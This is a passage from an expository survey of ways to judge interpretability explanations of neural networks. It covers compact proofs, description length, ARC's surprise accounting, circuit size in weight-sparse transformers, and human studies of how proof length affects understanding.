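Judged by proof length, the integral is a better explanation than "the layer doubles the angle", because the latter gives no proof shorter than brute force. But a person who knows only that the layer doubles the angle can predict its output about as well as someone who knows about the integral. The integral helps with other questions, such as what would happen if one deleted all the neurons whose offsets lie in one part of the circle.

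Yip and colleagues also made a discovery without using a proof. Earlier work had described two ways for such networks to add, "clock" and "pizza". A pizza network's scores should shrink when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the average of their positions is then close to the centre. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the scores of a supposed pizza network, and the clock formula fitted better, explaining 98% of the variation against 86%. They traced this to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually double the main one, which compensates when the average is near the centre.

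### Three explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

For modular addition, the newer explanation filled a gap in the older ones. For a related task, researchers had published explanations that seemed to conflict.

A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. One member must change nothing, each member must have one that undoes it, and $(xy)z$ must always equal $x(yz)$. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The six ways of rearranging three cards also form a group. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the swaps in the other order gives ACB and then CAB, so order matters in this group, unlike in addition.

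In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks, each with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, on the 120 rearrangements of five cards. Each network receives one of the 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements and has to identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices with their ReLU neurons and convert the product back into an answer. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues argued that the networks work by elimination. In their account, each neuron corresponds to one class of rearrangements, called a *coset*, such as all those that move the first card to the third slot. The neuron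 is inactive when the correct answer belongs to that class, and otherwise favours answers outside it.

Wu and colleagues found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't show how ReLU multiplies anything. The coset account is consistent with many possible weights, some of which would make a network perform badly. Their own explanation uses sets of vectors whose members the matrices only rearrange. For one kind of component in these networks, the explanation amounts to the following procedure with cards.

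1. Suppose the rearrangement $y$ comes first and $x$ second. The network gives each of the five slots a fixed number.
2. One neuron handles the move from the first slot to the third. It takes the number of the slot from which $x$ fills the third slot, and subtracts the number of the slot to which $y$ moves the first card.
3. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves the first card to the third slot. ReLU turns a negative result into zero, so in that case nothing happens.
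4. Other neurons do the same for the remaining moves. There are 25 in total, and all of them use the same five numbers.

For the correct answer, the two slots are the same for every card, so it loses no points. For a wrong answer, the two slots differ for at least two cards. The differences across the five cards sum to zero, because each slot appears once on each side of the subtraction. If the five numbers are all different, at least one difference must be positive, so every wrong answer loses points.

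The unified explanation also accounts for why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, which the earlier explanations didn't explain. A complete component needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one. This evidence for the unified explanation doesn't depend on any proof.

### What the proofs separated

To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues have $C$ build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. $C$ calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network, then the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The bound is the share of input pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible difference. Under the unified explanation, the idealised network's outputs for all 14,400 pairs are the same apart from relabelling, so $C$ needs to run it only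 once.

| Basis of the proof | Average bound over 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The averages hide a sharp split in the results for the unified explanation, which guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but gave a bound of zero for about half. The coset explanation gave zero for all of them, even when Wu and colleagues trained networks without a set of weights that this explanation leaves out. The matrix explanation alone gave no useful bound either, which is unsurprising because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

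Wu and colleagues measured running time instead of FLOPs. The new proof took about two-thirds less time than brute force, a modest saving given that its computation grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force's grows with the cube. Most of the remaining time goes into comparing the real network with the idealised one. Error terms dominated the largest-number proofs in the same way.

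The ranking seems right, and ablation would have been less likely to produce it. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by altering their networks, for example by swapping the weights for the two inputs, which destroyed performance. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53, which can't use cosets because 53 is prime and the group has no suitable smaller groups inside it. Every change had an effect in the same direction as before, so the test results were consistent with a different mechanism as well as with the coset account.

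As with the largest-number networks, though, a poor bound doesn't show that an explanation is false. All 100 networks had the pattern that Stander and colleagues described, and the bound doesn't reflect this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for cosets may give a looser bound than necessary, since there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They also wrote it for an explanation they considered incomplete. The comparison would be fairer if the supporters of each explanation wrote their own proof.

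The failures of the unified explanation were more informative. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them did not fit it. In some, the neurons did not all use the same slot numbers, and in others, some of the required neurons were missing. The reported averages imply that these 45 networks had bounds of almost exactly zero, while the other 55 averaged 91.7%. The bounds match the inspection partly because $C$ itself checks for some of these conditions. Still, Wu and colleagues say they discovered gaps in their understanding of some networks only by trying and failing to get good bounds.

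That helps with the earlier worry that researchers could blame any loose bound on structure they had missed, because here they could look for that structure in the weights and often found it. The method was less successful with another group, the 60 rearrangements of five cards that can be made with an even number of swaps, where 78% of the networks departed from the explanation.

The ranking also depends on which property of the network the proof bounds. Wu and colleagues tried to reuse their proofs to bound the networks' *loss*, which depends on how confident a network is as well as whether it is right. They got no meaningful bounds, even from the explanation that had guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy.

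### Completeness and ease of reading

Both studies favoured the explanation that accounts for more of the network, and in both that explanation requires more mathematics than the one it improves on. Understanding "the layer doubles the angle" takes only a picture of a clock, while understanding the integral takes trigonometry and calculus. The unified explanation, in its general form, combines the ideas behind both of its rivals. Neither study tested readers, so they provide no evidence on whether the favoured explanation is easier to use, and it is probably harder for someone without the mathematical background.

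A reader can follow the card version of the unified explanation without knowing what a group is, whereas Wu and colleagues' general version relies on representation theory, a branch of advanced algebra. For the component that both describe, the two versions lead to the same $C$, the same arithmetic and the same bound. Proof length therefore can't distinguish between them, though most readers would find the card version much easier to understand.

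### Crosscoders and larger models

Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive, and in both studies the researchers had to work out a proof strategy for one narrow task. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk, raises the possibility of an automated pipeline that finds trustworthy explanations of a model's behaviour. Crosscoders are one possible route to such a pipeline, since a procedure that turned any crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a trained crosscoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had introduced crosscoders as preliminary work.

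*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, gives such a procedure in outline. The crosscoder describes what happens at every layer in terms of one list of features, and the proof limits how far this description can be from the real activations. If $\varepsilon^{l}$ is the limit at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon^{l} = K^{l}\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \delta^{l}$$

where $K^{l}$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta^{l}$ limits the new error at that layer. Errors from early layers can therefore grow at each later one.

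The new error is large because features interact. To avoid checking every combination of features, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. Gross and his co-authors tested this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron on average, so the proof counted most of that effect as error. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model.

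Training can reduce the problem. Penalising a crosscoder for spreading its effect on a neuron over several features raised the largest feature's share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased the error in reconstructing the activations by about 25%. In one test on the middle layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

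They also checked whether the penalty made the features harder to interpret. GPT-4o described each feature, then used its descriptions to judge which examples activated the feature. It recognised 88% of the activating examples with the penalty and 90% without it, and correctly rejected 92% of the other examples with the penalty and 91% without it. So a change that should make a proof easier had almost no effect on how well a language model could describe the features. However, the scores without the penalty left little room for improvement, and no people took part.

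The method doesn't yet fully handle attention or the steps that rescale activations between layers. The researchers expect non-vacuous bounds to generally require longer proofs. Until they have such bounds, they can't use the method to rank two explanations of even a small language model, because every explanation would get a bound of zero.

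## Description length, surprise and circuit size

Researchers can also grade explanations without writing proofs. Some count the bits in an explanation, others the coincidences it leaves unexplained, and others the connections in a circuit.

The *description length* of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. One bit records a yes-or-no choice, and picking one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The digit network's table, which lists the larger digit for each of a hundred pairs, takes about 332 bits to write out entry by entry. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of the table is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which might be two loops and an instruction to print the larger number. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so people use the shortest one they have found, whose length is only an upper limit on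 the Kolmogorov complexity.

Both quantities depend on the language. A program that prints the table is shorter in a language with a built-in command for the larger of two numbers. In a language made for the purpose, a single character could print the whole table. A standard theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

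$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

for every text $x$, where $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ in language $U$. The constant is the length of a program in $U$ that can run programs written in $V$. It hardly matters for a text of a billion bits. But an explanation of a circuit may be only two sentences long, and $c$ can easily be larger than the difference between two such explanations, so a change of language can reverse their order.

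The language also includes what the reader already knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this explicit by writing description length as $|E|_B$, where $E$ is the explanation and $B$ is the background theory. Anyone reporting a description length should therefore state $B$, just as anyone comparing two proofs should name the library the proofs use.

Even with the language fixed, a shorter text may be harder to use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a zip file, which does not obviously provide more understanding than the original. It concludes that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. This is reasonable, but we can't identify those compressions by counting bits.

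### Compressing the network or its trace

Gross objected to compressing the network itself because the description "it computes the maximum" leaves out the mechanism. That description is true of a network that attends to the largest number, one that sorts all four numbers and one that compares them in pairs, but each of these networks has a different trace.

Counting the bits needed to reproduce the trace also doesn't help. A program that contains the weights and a loop over all inputs can print the entire trace, and it is barely longer than the list of weights, even if the weights are random. Gross must therefore want to compress the *computation* needed to establish something about the trace.

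Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, told Gross in an online exchange (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that it was premature to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's precision and its description length. He wrote that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the way that a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A blueprint of every plate and cable would not help the scholar, who first needs to know what a combustion engine is. For a language model, the equivalent of that knowledge would be a sketch of a program that can talk and that Bushnaq could write himself, without training a model.

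Gross replied that the relevant length is that of the record of running the network on all its training data, not that of the blueprint. He treats this record as the uncompressed explanation and ties understanding to compressing it. He also thought that a frame-by-frame account of the moving car would eventually convince a scholar who knew how sparks form and how petrol burns. The scholar would then only have to fit the whole explanation into their head at once. He added that for neural networks we already have the equivalent of sparks and petrol, namely floating-point operations.

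Gross is right that a list of parts is a poor baseline, since a reader still has to work out what the parts do together. However, the frame-by-frame account is like a brute-force proof. It could convince the scholar that the car moves, but Bushnaq was mostly asking for an explanation that a person can hold in mind. Gross and Bushnaq also want different things explained. An account of combustion applies to almost any petrol car but proves nothing about a particular Corolla, which may have a blocked fuel line. The general account is much more useful for a transfer task, such as building a different engine.

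Another participant doubted that language models have anything like a combustion engine to discover, and suspected that any illuminating explanation would be tremendously complex. Bushnaq has not abandoned description length, and co-wrote a paper on minimising "mechanistic description length", which is discussed in AXRP's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The paper's method splits a network's weights into a sum of simple components and tries to make only a few of them matter for any one input.

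### Minimum description length for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders make it convenient to count bits, because they already rewrite a network's activations in terms of a fixed dictionary. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine sending the activations to a friend, who has to reconstruct them to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then lists which features are active, and how strongly, for each token (a word or part of a word). The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the autoencoder that meets the agreed error with the fewest bits in total.

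With enough text, the cost of the dictionary becomes negligible. The cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits used for each strength. Naming one feature out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. Researchers usually look for the smallest $L_0$ that gives a certain accuracy, but a smaller $L_0$ typically requires a larger dictionary, which makes each active feature more expensive to name. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending activations from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with $B = 7$.

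| What the sender transmits | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| The features of a published autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | about 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but it multiplies 7 by 1,999 where the formula adds them. The published autoencoder needs fewer bits either way, though the difference is much smaller than the paper implies. The sparsest dictionary is a lookup table, like the hundred-line table for the digit network but far larger.

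With the corrected figure, the number of bits needed to send the dictionary matters more. The published autoencoder has about 19 million numbers in its dictionary. At 8 bits each, sending them takes about 154 million bits, and the savings per token make up for this after about 39,000 tokens. The lookup table in the last row is ruled out mainly because its dictionary has more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody could ever send it. The extra 600 bits per token matter much less.

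The comparison is also a little unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder preserves only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods preserve all of it. Such a loss may matter more than it seems. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders he knew of into a language model usually makes the model perform as if it had been trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

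Sparsity and description length can also disagree about which features to use. Suppose half of all texts are in French, half are about food, and the two are unrelated. A feature that is active with probability $p$ costs an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 0.81 for one quarter. An autoencoder with one feature for French and one for food needs 2 bits per text and has one active feature on average. Another autoencoder might have three features, for French texts about food, other French texts and other texts about food. It has only 0.75 active features on average, so it is sparser, but it needs 2.43 bits. The reader also has an extra feature to learn and gets nothing for it.

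This is a simple case of *feature splitting*, in which larger dictionaries divide a concept into narrower ones. Splitting always reduces the number of active features in such cases, but it reduces the description length only if the two concepts occur together often enough. If all French texts and no others were about food, a combined feature would need 1 bit instead of 2.

The extra 0.43 bits come from sending each feature separately. A sender could instead use one code for the four possible kinds of text, which would take exactly 2 bits with either dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out because they want readers to be able to understand each feature without knowing about the others, a condition they call *independent additivity*. In this example, the requirement about readers favours the better dictionary, while compression alone would leave the two tied.

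They allow one exception, for concepts that form a hierarchy. If half of all texts are about animals and half of those are about birds, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per text. Sending "animal" first, and then whether the animal is a bird only if there is one, takes 1.5 bits. But the second scheme has an average of 0.75 active features instead of 0.5, so someone looking for sparsity would not choose it.

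Ayonrinde and colleagues ran only one experiment of this kind, using pictures of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, all with the same reconstruction error. With many active features, the dictionary contained dots and small fragments. With very few, it contained nearly whole digits that resembled the training examples. An intermediate number gave the shortest description, with a dictionary of longer strokes that many digits share. Most people would probably agree that strokes are the natural parts of a digit, but the researchers judged this by looking at the features and did not test readers.

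Description length also counts only numbers, and leaves out the phrase a person needs for each feature to use a dictionary. Specifying feature 14,206 takes about 14.6 bits whether it responds to French or to a pattern that nobody can describe.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the problem to the worst-case error terms, and adds that proving a lack of structure is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious estimate if the digits have no pattern.

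A *heuristic explanation* relies on estimates of this kind. The person making the estimate assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and revises the estimate if someone points out more. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the largest-number networks by roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were, but unlike those bounds, an estimate can be too high.

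ARC grades these explanations by adding two kinds of surprise. Something that had probability $p$ contributes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise. The first kind is the surprise left in the fact, which depends on how likely the fact was to happen by chance given the explanation. The second is the surprise in the explanation itself, or how many things in it just happened to work out. These play the same roles as the tightness of a bound and the length of a proof, but they can be added because both are measured in bits.

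ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left in the fact | Total |
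|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

1. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input. Each TRUE is a surprise of 1 bit, which makes 256 bits.
2. The final gate could have been an AND, so noticing that it is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate returns TRUE in three cases out of four, so each TRUE is now a surprise of only $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits.
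3. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Of these 15 pairs, the eight at the inputs always have a NOT gate on exactly one side. The other seven always match. This costs 15 more bits and raises the expected chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%.
4. Every AND gate in one half has an OR gate as its counterpart in the other. This costs 7 more bits. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A or not B", so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, and no surprise is left.

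ARC also suggests that the search for a better explanation can stop when the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that went into producing the fact, because there is then no reason to expect a better one. Here the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its negation, which fixed 23 yes-or-no choices. By the same rule, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of facts that a network has memorised if no other explanation has less total surprise.

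By this standard, a table would be a poor explanation of the digit network. Its hundred right answers have a surprise of about 332 bits if each of the ten digits was equally likely. By a rough count, the explanation based on attention and copying has a surprise of 55 bits. Of these, 22 come from ten attention scores happening to be in increasing order, and 33 from ten digits each happening to raise the right answer. This count ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

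One advantage of surprise accounting over proof length is that it gives partial credit. Pointing out the final OR gate proves nothing about the circuit, but it removes more than half of the surprise. But the credit doesn't always match a person's progress. Finding the pattern of NOT gates gives someone most of the final explanation, yet it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits.

The total also grows with the circuit, even when the explanation a person needs stays the same. A circuit built the same way with 16 inputs would have a total of 47 bits instead of 23, but for either circuit a reader needs to know only that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. Like unexplained dimensionality, surprise mainly measures how many separate facts about the network have to hold.

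### Estimates from weights, judged against sampling

ARC has since moved to a goal that does not involve readers. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC's work in 2025 came to focus on outperforming random sampling. People usually estimate how often a network makes a certain mistake by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes. ARC wants algorithms that use the network's structure to estimate this at least as accurately as sampling does, for the same amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that such an algorithm exists for anything that sampling can estimate. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

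An earlier ARC paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often a model produces a very rare output. Extrapolating from the model's internal values worked better than plain sampling but worse than *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling.

The first clear success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies MLPs, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons, with random weights. Its method, *cumulant propagation*, calculates how the weights change summary statistics such as the mean and variance. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, this produces an estimate without running the network, and for wide networks the estimate is more accurate than sampling.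 The paper compares the two methods in FLOPs, nearly all of which come from matrix multiplications in both methods, so the result should also hold for running time.

The paper conjectures that an estimate based on reasoning about the network can match any other procedure, provided one also knows how training selected the weights. It calls the conjecture bold because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

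ARC regards random networks as the base case of a kind of proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder. One idea in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. Such a distribution would compress the weights efficiently, so success might again depend on description length.

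This is probably the cleanest test of whether a machine can use a network's structure, since a method either gives a better estimate for the same computation or doesn't. It doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation, and ARC doesn't claim that it does. According to *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC's aim is "full, algorithmic understanding" instead of the partial human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. The first success fits this aim well, because a random network has no learned mechanism for a person to understand.

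### Circuit size

Circuit size is closer to what interpretability researchers read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used it as their main measure of interpretability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

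They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every part of the model outside it was held at its average activation. An *edge* is a single nonzero weight that connects two parts of the circuit. The measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

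One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces.

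Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, so they also tried to understand three circuits themselves. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did so in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. They also caused mistakes in the full model by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

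These are good tests of understanding because the researchers used an explanation to predict failures they had not seen. But the only readers were the people who had found the circuits. Nobody has tested whether outsiders understand a circuit with 9 edges better than one with 150, so there is no evidence that having 16 times fewer edges makes a circuit correspondingly easier to understand.

The bracket circuit also shows how much the edge count depends on what is included. The circuit has 4 edges in its simplified diagram, fewer than the quotation circuit, yet Gao and colleagues were only "reasonably confident" about it, compared with "confident" about the quotation circuit. Its 6 main components are connected by 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 such edges.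 The diagram also doesn't show that the strength of the bracket signal matters as well as its presence, and this dependence on strength explains the mistakes on long lists.

Edge counts also depend on the choice of parts. Bushnaq gives the hypothetical example of a model that represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. If the parts are animals, a circuit that stores facts about elephants has one edge, but a circuit that uses size has a thousand. If the parts are attributes, the elephant circuit has fifty edges and the size circuit has one. No single choice makes both circuits small. The choice of parts also affects comparisons between studies, because a circuit made of whole attention heads will have far fewer edges than one made of individual weights, even if it is no easier to understand.

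Circuit size can also conflict with description length. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved. But recording which weights are nonzero takes more bits in a larger model, so the network with the smaller circuits had the longer description.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, so it is unclear how far the approach can scale. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. Studying single weights doesn't require choosing a task, but it can't replace an account of the circuit, because the same weight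 may contribute differently to several circuits.

### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to put these measures in order. Their framework draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of these most important for choosing between explanations. One is simplicity. Another is fruitfulness, which means success in predicting new observations. The third is being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change to the explanation $E$ would increase

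$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observations if the explanation is correct and $k(E)$ is its complexity. This virtue rules out explanations that someone has patched to fit the data, but it requires a choice of $k$, so it depends on how one measures simplicity.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of simplicity. *Parsimony* is the number of entities in an explanation, *conciseness* is its description length, and *complexity* is its Kolmogorov complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard parsimony as the weakest, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity and because a very complicated entity counts the same as a simple one. The number of active features in an autoencoder and the number of edges in a circuit both measure parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that switching from sparsity to description length solves three problems for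 autoencoders, including unwanted feature splitting. This seems generous, given that the evidence in *Interpretability as Compression* comes from calculations with idealised features and one set of handwritten digits.

They call compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account, directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and generally gives non-vacuous bounds only for explanations that describe real causes. Their main reservation is that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

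However, when Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess compact proofs, they measure a proof's simplicity by the computation needed to check it. Their verdict therefore relies on a fourth kind of simplicity, which they don't compare with the three in the framework (number of entities, number of bits and program length). It can differ greatly from program length, for example, because a very short program can generate a brute-force proof that takes an enormous amount of computation to check.

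They do call for the field to agree on a definition of simplicity, so that researchers could plot any two explanations by accuracy and simplicity and see whether one was better on both. But the virtues are meant to indicate whether an explanation is true, and a definition of simplicity that does this well might still be a poor guide to what people find easy to follow.

The table below lists cases in which existing measures disagree. Lower values are better, and the value for the first explanation comes first.

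| Two explanations | Measure that favours the first | Measure that favours the second |
|---|---|---|
| A largest-number network: "it computes the maximum", or attention and copying | Bits of text | Computation needed to check it |
| GPT-2's activations: one entry per possible text, or a published autoencoder | Active features (1 against 65) | Bits per token (about 2,006 against 1,405) |
| French and food: three narrow features, or two broad ones | Average active features (0.75 against 1) | Bits per text (2.43 against 2) |
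| ARC's circuit: the final OR gate only, or the full pattern | Surprise in the explanation (1 against 23 bits) | Total surprise (107.25 against 23 bits) |
| Two circuits in sparse models: brackets, or quotation marks | Edges in the published diagram (4 against 9) | Edges linking the main components to the rest of the network (283 against 41) |
| Bushnaq's model: in terms of animals, or of attributes | Connections in the elephant circuit (1 against 50) | Connections in the size circuit (1,000 against 1) |

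## Whether people find shorter explanations easier

When two measures disagree about which explanation is simpler, the way to choose between them is to test the explanations on people. Researchers have run several experiments in which length varied, but they used proofs in logic, sets of rules and categories of imaginary animals rather than proofs about neural networks. Their measurements ranged from the time people took and the errors they made to their opinions about beauty.

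### Long and short versions of the same proof

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test, which had only 16 students. Each student received four proofs in *description logic*, a family of formal languages for stating how categories relate. The students already knew some first-order logic and watched a ten-minute introduction. Each proof started from a list of medical or biological statements and reached a conclusion that looks wrong, so that students would need the proof to see how it followed. Every proof had a long and a short version, each written both as text and as a tree of formulas. Each student saw each of these four versions once, with a different topic each time.

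One proof concludes that there are no cell cultures. According to the statements, every cell culture contains an atom and contains only cells, so it must contain something that is both an atom and a cell. But every cell is a compound, and nothing is both an atom and a compound. The short version of this proof is about 150 words long, and the long version is about 270. Many of the extra words add very little information. For example, the long version states twice that anything that is an atom as well as a cell is an atom and a cell. The researchers produced the short proofs by leaving out such tautologies and merging some simple steps.

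Students rated the difficulty of each proof from 1 to 5 and rated the short versions as easier (β = −0.29, where 0 would mean no relationship). Length, format and the combination of the two explained 14% of the variation in the ratings, and the rest came from other things, such as the topic and the student. Each version received the same number of ratings, so squaring β gives the share for length alone, about 8%.

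The regression also treats the 64 ratings as if they came from 64 different people, although each student gave four. It has 60 degrees of freedom, which is 64 minus the four numbers it estimates. Some students probably found everything easier than others did. Comparing each student only with themselves would remove those differences and might make the effect of length clearer, but it could also make the effect less certain if length bothers some students much more than others.

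At the end, the students ranked the four versions from easiest to hardest.

| Version | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Short tree | 1.5 |
| Short text | 2 |
| Long tree | 2 |
| Long text | 3.5 |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and both were between the long text and a short version. The rankings therefore provide little evidence that a longer tree is harder than a shorter one. Perhaps a reader can skip a trivial step in a tree at a glance, but has to read a sentence to find out that it is trivial. One student did rank the long text first, and said of texts in general that their redundancy "helps with connecting".

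Students with more experience of logic tended to rate the proofs as easier. The researchers expected less experienced students to prefer the long text to the short tree, and more experienced ones to prefer the long tree to the long text, but found neither pattern. With only 16 students, the researchers could have missed a small or moderate difference.

These results are opinions about difficulty. The students also thought aloud, and a logic expert scored their understanding in each recording from 1 (none) to 3 (complete), but Borgwardt and colleagues don't report whether the scores differed between long and short proofs. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) presents the experiment again and adds that the researchers excluded one participant, who rated the proofs as easy without understanding them. A study that collected only ratings couldn't detect this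 kind of mistake.

The 2022 paper also describes three larger online studies, with 101, 173 and 108 people. These included objective tasks, such as finding a correct replacement for one step of a proof or spotting the errors in a summary. None varied length, so the evidence on length still comes from the 16 students. But preferences can mislead, since the 173 people in the second study tended to rank trees above texts yet did no better with trees when answering questions. The questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference, as the average score was 2.36 out of 12. An easier version with 108 people also found no advantage for either format.

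Alrabbaa and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Schiller and colleagues (2017) that used short and long textual explanations. Opinions about conciseness in that experiment were mixed and not very strong.

Nobody in these studies saw a proof that was too short. One can always merge a proof's steps into a single step from the premises to the conclusion. For the cell cultures, this would be a list of five statements followed by "therefore, there are no cell cultures". This proof is valid and has the fewest possible steps, but readers would have to work out the argument themselves. Alrabbaa and colleagues say that a proof should be neither too detailed nor too short, and they would like to test whether people do better with a proof than with the premises alone. So far, we know only that students prefer a proof without its most obvious padding.

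### Lines, new concepts and repetition

The best evidence on how length affects speed and accuracy comes from sets of rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and told them that a machine learning system had worked out what various aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed. The explanation was a list of rules. For example, one rule might be that if the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants spices, or vegetables and grains. Because the questions were about aliens, nobody could answer from experience.

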